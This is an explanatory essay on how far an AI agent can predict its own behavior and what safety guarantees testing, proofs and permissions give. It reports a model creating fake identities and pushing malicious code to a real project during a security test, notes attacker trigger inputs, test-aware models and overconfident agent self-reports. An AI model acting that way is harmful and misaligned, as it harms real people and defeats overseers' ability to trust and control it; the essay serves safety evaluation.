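*Me, Myself, and π* found that, across its benchmark, models without special training predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time). The models had to predict a word in their answer, or their choice in an ethical dilemma, without reasoning first, because reasoning would have let them simulate the answer.

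The dilemmas test whether the model can forecast where its reasoning will lead before it does the reasoning, which M's owner might care about. GPT-5.2's forecasts matched its later choices much more closely than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas did, so it was doing more than reporting its first reaction. But the comparison with other models didn't include the adjustment for similarity that Song and colleagues recommend. Also, two of the benchmark's four tasks don't concern future behavior. In one, the model reads a response and must identify which of five similar questions produced it.

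*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) studied what a model can report about its present internal state. In a method called concept injection, the experimenter records the internal activity produced by a concept, such as text in capital letters. The experimenter then adds that pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything from which they could have inferred it.

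In another experiment, the experimenter inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model later called it an accident. When the experimenter also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the internal state changed the report. However, it concerns only present and past states, and Lindsey stresses that failures are still the norm. A model that can detect an injected concept may be no better at predicting its future behavior.

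In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) trained models to report facts about their own computations. Many language models contain groups of small subnetworks called experts and choose a few of them for each token. One task was to name the expert that a given layer had ranked highest for a given word. With 256 experts, a random guess is right one time in 256, and nothing in the text reveals the answer. Models from several families learned to answer well above chance, although training failed on some related questions. When two experts were almost exactly tied, the model could name both but only guess which ranked higher.

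Most of these questions are about computations the model has already finished. Some are about the probabilities it gave to the next token, which are a kind of forecast, but only one token ahead. The training method matters more for self-forecasting than the questions do. Geiping also found that training changes the states that the model is learning to report, so he recomputed the correct answers at every step from the model's current weights. When a state changed during training, the trained models mostly reported the new one. The same method could in principle keep M's forecast of its deletion rate up to date. It would take far more computation, because each new answer would require many rollouts, whereas a single pass through the network already produces the ranking of experts.

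### Forecasting success at a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models were overconfident when asked to estimate their chance of solving a programming task before trying it. When they could choose which risky tasks to accept, their choices were fairly rational given their estimates, so poor decisions came mainly from poor estimates. During longer tasks, most OpenAI models became slightly better at telling success from failure, while Claude models became worse at it and more overconfident.

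Language models can still be overconfident after finishing a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents completed tasks and then estimated the chance that they had succeeded. Gemini's average estimate was 77%, but it had succeeded in 22% of cases. The estimates tended to be most accurate when agents were told to look for bugs in the work, though they were still too high.

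Training can help models predict their own behavior. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to state, at each step, how likely the current attempt was to succeed. The correct answers came from the outcomes of the agents' own attempts during training, so they required no extra work to collect and reflected a recent version of the agent. Even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of the outcome.

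These predictions don't have to come from self-knowledge, because hard tasks are hard for most models. On factual accuracy, Blandfort and Pawar found almost nothing specific to any one model. An accurate forecast based only on the task is just as useful to a company deciding when to call a human.

### Judging an act and predicting it

If M tells its owner that deleting the log would be wrong, the owner might expect M to leave the log alone. That inference is risky, and agents can do much worse things than delete a log. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with open internet access and some safety filters off. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that, during the testing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a real project on the software site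 GitHub. By Anthropic's count, the model's actions outside the test affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

A model may call such an attack harmful when a user asks about it and still carry it out while pursuing a goal, just as people sometimes do things they consider wrong.

Whether an act is harmful is a separate question from whether M will do it. Many users would probably treat M's judgment that an act is harmful as a prediction of M's behavior, so M's owner should at least ask the two questions separately.

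### Why no theorem explains these errors

In the tests that asked models to predict rates, the models gave their forecasts in one conversation and acted in others that didn't include the forecasts, so they couldn't read a forecast and do the opposite. Undecidability doesn't explain the errors either, because each test had a limited number of situations and runs, and the researchers found the rates by running the model.

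The models scored 0.04 when the question used the word "you" and 0.16 when it was about AI agents in general, with the same description and about the same effort. A lack of computing time alone therefore doesn't explain the low score, and a limit imposed by logic wouldn't depend on whether a question contains the word "you". The time hierarchy theorem implies that every fast forecaster is wrong about some programs, but not that a model must misjudge how often it gives in to a user who disagrees. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because none of these forecasts was a proof.

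The shift during training comes closest to an in-principle limit, because the same weights produce both the forecast and the behavior. For some model and training method, every round of training might change the behavior, so that the forecast never became accurate. Gemma's result shows that this doesn't always happen. Developers can also avoid the problem by leaving the weights unchanged and giving M access to a table of its measured rates. M could then look up "30 deletions in 100 rollouts" and report it correctly, but this would require no more insight into itself than any other reader of the table has.

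## Which guarantees about itself can a system still give?

If M can look up its own record, it can truthfully report that it kept the log in all 3,000 rollouts, but its owner will also want to know what this implies about the next ten million jobs. The theorems allow some guarantees already discussed: a checker can stay accurate by abstaining, a logical inductor can trust its later beliefs in the long run, and a theory can prove that it has no short proof of a contradiction. Other guarantees are of more practical use to M's owner, though some no longer hold after M's weights are updated, and some have to come from a person or program other than M.

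### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Let p be the probability that M deletes the log in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability that n runs are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For small p, the chance of n clean independent runs, (1 − p)^n, is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. If the failure rate p were above 3/n, n clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time. So after n clean independent runs, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

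After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on M's failure rate is 0.1%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses to get the expected number of failures. At 0.1%, ten million uses would lead to an expected 10,000 deletions. M's true rate may be zero, but the tests can't rule out that many. To reduce that figure to one, the owner would need 30 million clean runs, three times the number of uses in the deployment.

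The 95% is not the probability that M's rate is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on how likely a bad M was before the tests. If M deletes the log once during the 3,000 runs, the bound rises to about 0.16%. If the engineer then retrains M to fix the problem, she has to start counting again, because the earlier runs tested a different program.

The runs must also be independent draws from the situations in which M will be used. Suppose the engineer uses only 30 prompts and runs each 100 times. If a tenth of all prompts always made M delete the log, she would still have a 4% chance of picking 30 harmless ones, so her 3,000 runs can't exclude a failure rate of nearly 10%. The bound also assumes that she notices every failure, and it doubles if her monitoring software misses half of them.

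An attacker can make the bound useless without making it false. Suppose one input in a billion contains a sentence that always makes M delete the log. The average rate of deletion is then tiny, and the tests will almost certainly not find any. But an attacker who finds the sentence can put it in every input, and M will delete the log every time.

A failure-rate bound from testing loosens but still holds if a change of situation only affects how common familiar inputs are. If no input becomes more than five times as common as it was in the tests, the failure rate can rise at most fivefold, so a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. The tests give no bound for inputs that could never have come up in them. A model that recognizes tests creates the same problem.

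M can calculate 3/n itself, but someone else should choose the test inputs and keep the record. Otherwise, the guarantee depends on M's honesty and competence.

### Extrapolating from near misses

The 3/n rule uses only whether M deleted the log, but a deletion was more likely in some clean runs than in others. With access to M's probabilities, the engineer may find that one prompt leads to a deletion once in nine million runs and another once in 3,000, even if she has never seen a deletion.

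In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that it leads to the unwanted behavior and calculate the score −ln(−ln p). Among the highest-scoring prompts, the score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the prompt's rarity. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts.

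In an invented example for M, each tenfold increase in rarity halves −ln p:

| How rare the prompt is | −ln p | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2 | 13.5% |

The engineer can estimate the first two rows from 1,000 test prompts. The worst of 100,000 prompts is forecast to make M delete the log about once in seven runs.

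Jones and Tong's group tested the method on prompts that asked Claude models how to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across a wider set of test sizes and models, the forecast was that close in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. The deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. The test and deployment prompts came from the same source, and no attacker adapted to the model.

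The method does worse if deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They also built a game in which a model must keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimized attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A better forecasting formula won't help if common prompts contain little information about rare ones.

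Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model to fit the forecast. Training on the forecast's error reduced the squared error in the password game by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. To prevent this, they normally block changes that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score. In a run without this safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. They have trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

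### Measuring very small probabilities

Even on a single prompt, it can take tens of thousands of runs to measure a rare failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with importance sampling. The engineer makes an altered copy of M that misbehaves more often, by adding a pattern to its internal activity. She samples outputs from the copy and corrects for the alteration. If M gives an output y the probability p(y) and the copy gives it q(y), each output that deletes the log counts as

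p(y)/q(y),

and every other output counts as 0. The average estimates M's own probability of deletion. For example, suppose the copy deletes the log in half of its runs, and M is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to produce each of those outputs. The estimate is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

Angell and Singhal's team could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition requires. The estimate will be too low if the altered copy can't produce every bad output that M can.

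The same researchers showed how much a single run can miss. They gave models 313 harmful requests without special tricks. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Innocent rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate that is accurate for "free up disk space" may therefore be badly wrong for "clean up the server".

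When the input is rare, the engineer needs other methods. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small models that always choose their most likely token, and estimated the share of inputs that would lead to a particular token. Searching for inputs that produce the token was more accurate than extrapolating from the model's internal values, and both worked better than plain sampling.

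In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no suitable input and so estimated zero, while extrapolation tended to overestimate. Their method splits a rare event into more common steps, much as a one-in-a-billion event can consist of nine one-in-ten events in a row. It was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, the older extrapolation could be the better choice. This matters for M's owner, who would rather make an unnecessary backup than lose the log.

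All these methods give estimates, without a guarantee like the 3/n bound. They also need access to M's internal values or output probabilities, which a company that rents M may not have. M can run the calculations itself if it has that access. Whoever runs them has to repeat them after each update to the weights.

### Checking one answer

By Rice's theorem, no method can determine for every program whether all its answers are correct. Checking a single answer may still be easy. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan built a theory on this difference in 1989. A *program checker* for some task receives a program P and an input x, and may also run P on other inputs. It has to meet two conditions, each with high probability:

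- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts.
- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker rejects.

If a program P gives the right answer on input x but makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may either accept the answer or report a bug. It therefore never has to decide whether P is correct on every input.

For some tasks, a program can even correct its own mistakes, as Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed soon afterwards. Suppose P is supposed to multiply x by a fixed number and give the remainder after division by N. The correct function f satisfies

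f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for every r, with all sums and differences taken as remainders. Suppose P is wrong on 1% of inputs, and x may be one of them. If we choose r at random, then r and x + r are each equally likely to be any input. The chance that P is wrong on at least one of them is at most 2%, so P(x + r) − P(r) is right at least 98% of the time. If we do this eleven times and take the majority answer, it will be wrong less than once in 30 million attempts.

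This turns a guarantee about most inputs into one about every input, even one that an attacker chose, because the attacker doesn't know r. P has to be a fixed function whose answers don't depend on earlier questions, and the task needs a suitable mathematical structure. Nobody knows how to replace "free up disk space" with two random requests whose results combine into the right one. M could use the method to check some of its arithmetic, but not its decision about the log. After an update, the engineer would have to confirm that the error rate is still low enough.

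### Answers that come with a proof

A system can also attach a proof to each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained models to do this in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. Such a model gives an answer and then tries to prove to a verifier, a simple program that a person wrote for the task, that the answer is correct. The verifier must be *sound*, meaning that for every input, it accepts any wrong answer with probability at most some small number s, no matter which system is trying to convince it or how much computing power that system has.

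A model is β-self-proving if it convinces the verifier with probability at least β on inputs from a given distribution. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this success rate is only an average over inputs, whereas soundness covers every prover.

The main experiment used greatest common divisors. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, and gives the numbers −1 and 3 as proof. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that

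84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side, so it must divide 6 and can't be larger than 6. If the model had answered 12, the verifier would have rejected it because 12 doesn't divide 30. If it had answered 3, no proof would have worked, because adding multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6.

Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, as the following example shows. From any program a, we can build a new program meant to find greatest common divisors. Given two numbers, it runs a for as many steps as the larger number. If a hasn't stopped by then, the new program gives the correct answer, and otherwise it answers 1. It makes a mistake on some input exactly when a eventually stops, so no method can tell for every a whether the new program is always correct. But checking a single answer doesn't require settling that question. If the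 program answers 1 for 84 and 30, the verifier will reject that answer without reading the program's code.

Amit and Goldwasser's group trained a small transformer on numbers up to 10,000. With ordinary training, it gave the right divisor 99.8% of the time but no proofs. After training on examples with proofs, it proved 60.3% of its answers. Further training that rewarded accepted proofs raised this to 78.3%, and training on intermediate steps of the calculation reached 96%. That last model was right 98.6% of the time, so the verifier rejected some correct answers because they lacked a valid proof. The verifier could never accept a wrong answer, because s is 0 in this task.

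Such proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, but producing them may take far too long. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses "doubly-efficient" proofs, which an honest prover can produce in polynomial time and a verifier can check in near-linear time, which grows only slightly faster than the length of the input.

M could submit a cleanup plan to the verifier, listing the files to delete and the location of an identical backup for each. The verifier compares every file with its backup, checks that the log isn't on the list, and then deletes the files itself. M has no other way to delete anything. This check can confirm that the backups exist, but not that the plan is wise. For example, a colleague might be about to wipe the backup disk.

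M can issue this guarantee itself because nobody has to trust M, although somebody else has to write the verifier and prove it sound. Soundness holds for all provers, so it survives every update of M's weights. An updated M may produce fewer valid proofs, and a contrarian M may produce none, but neither can get a false statement accepted except with probability s.

### Restriction by design

M's owner can also restrict which programs M may run. Some programming languages allow only programs that halt. A simple way to ensure this is to permit only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin.

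The diagonal argument shows that no program in such a language can run every program in that language.

This limitation helps the forecaster F. F can correctly predict every program in the language by running it and reporting what happens, although F has to be written in a more powerful language. No program in the restricted language can contain F or do what F does, so none can be the contrarian program that defeats it. If M may run only scripts in this language, F can predict each of them on any given input. But a script that halts may take a billion years to do so, since even a few nested loops can run that long.

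The software around M can limit the waiting time by stopping every job after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues suggest such a limit for agents that run in a loop. They also describe a filter that substitutes a safe default for any output the judge rejects. The software can limit actions too. If it allows M at most 20 file deletions per job, no job can destroy more than 20 files, whatever M reads and whoever wrote it. This limit doesn't control which files M deletes, so they could include the log.

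The log needs protection that M can't alter. For example, the operating system's permissions can let M's account add lines to the log but not change existing lines or delete the log. If the permission system works, the log then stays intact whatever M outputs, regardless of prompts, attackers or updates to M's weights.

M can't give this guarantee alone. M could write the protective software and supply a proof that it works, but somebody else would have to install and control it.

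The guarantee also covers only what the engineer thought to protect. M could fill the disk so that nothing more can be added to the log, add thousands of misleading lines, or persuade a colleague with the right permissions to delete the log. Another drawback of the restriction is that M can no longer delete an old log when its owner wants it deleted.

### A range of possible behavior

The owner may want to know what an unrestricted M would do in a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived how far past behavior can determine this. They assume an agent acts as if it has a model of the world and chooses the action with the highest expected score under that model. They also assume the agent is *grounded*, meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of each action in the situation where people observed the agent. Observers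 know those effects but not the rest of the model.

Suppose M can either clear a cache or delete the log, and a job scores 1 if it goes well and 0 if it doesn't. The disk was full in a fraction q of past jobs. In those jobs, clearing the cache succeeded 95% of the time and deleting the log 10% of the time. The owner now plans to fill every disk on purpose. Disks that filled up naturally may be unusual in other ways, so these rates may not apply to disks that wouldn't have filled up on their own.

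For the other jobs, nobody has observed what would have happened with a full disk. In the worst case, M believes that clearing the cache would always fail in them and that deleting the log would always succeed. M's expected advantage from clearing the cache is then

0.95q − (0.10q + 1 − q) = 1.85q − 1.

If q is 90%, this is 0.665. M prefers to clear the cache even in the worst case, so its owner can rule out a deletion. If q is 30%, the result is −0.445, and the owner can't rule it out. The result changes sign when q is about 54%.

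Bellot and Richens's group call an agent weakly predictable if observers can rule out at least one action, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds constant. The advantage of one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Since this range includes both positive and negative values, observers can't rule out either treatment.

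When the condition for ruling out an action fails, two different world models fit all the observations but lead to different choices, so a cleverer analysis of the same behavior wouldn't help. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, no amount of past behavior rules out any action.

The assumptions are demanding. The data must include the effects of deleting the log, so the engineer has to observe some deletions, at least in a sandbox. M must also pursue the score she recorded. If it has learned another goal, which might be unrelated to the score, its behavior gives no useful bound. Small errors in M's beliefs only widen the range. Current language models also seem unlikely to choose actions this way, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings could greatly change how often models misbehave.

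Anyone with the records, including M, can calculate the bound, but no one can establish from the records alone that M meets the assumptions. The bound can still hold after M's weights are updated, because its numbers describe the actions' effects on the server. But it holds only if the new version is still grounded and pursues the same score, so someone has to check both again.

### Guarantees and updates

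The table compares the guarantees for M:

| Guarantee | What it covers | Can M issue it? | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/n bound | Average failure rate on inputs like those tested | Yes, if others choose the inputs and keep the record | Test again |
| Extrapolation and small-probability estimates | Rare failures, without a firm bound | Yes, with access to its probabilities or internal values | Estimate again |
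| Self-correction | Every input, for a few mathematical tasks | Yes, if others confirm its error rate | Confirm the error rate again |
| Answer with a proof | One answer at a time | Yes, with a verifier that others trust | Still sound, but M may prove less |
| Hard limits and permissions | Every output M could produce | No | Still holds |
| Range of behavior | Actions M won't choose after a known change | Yes, if others establish the assumptions | Check the assumptions again |

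When a system is updated often, statistical guarantees require more tests than the 3/n rule suggests. Suppose the company updates M every week and runs 3,000 new tests each time. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so two or three of the 52 bounds in a year could be too low. To keep the chance of any wrong bound that year below 5%, the company would need about 7,000 clean runs a week for the same limit of 0.1%.
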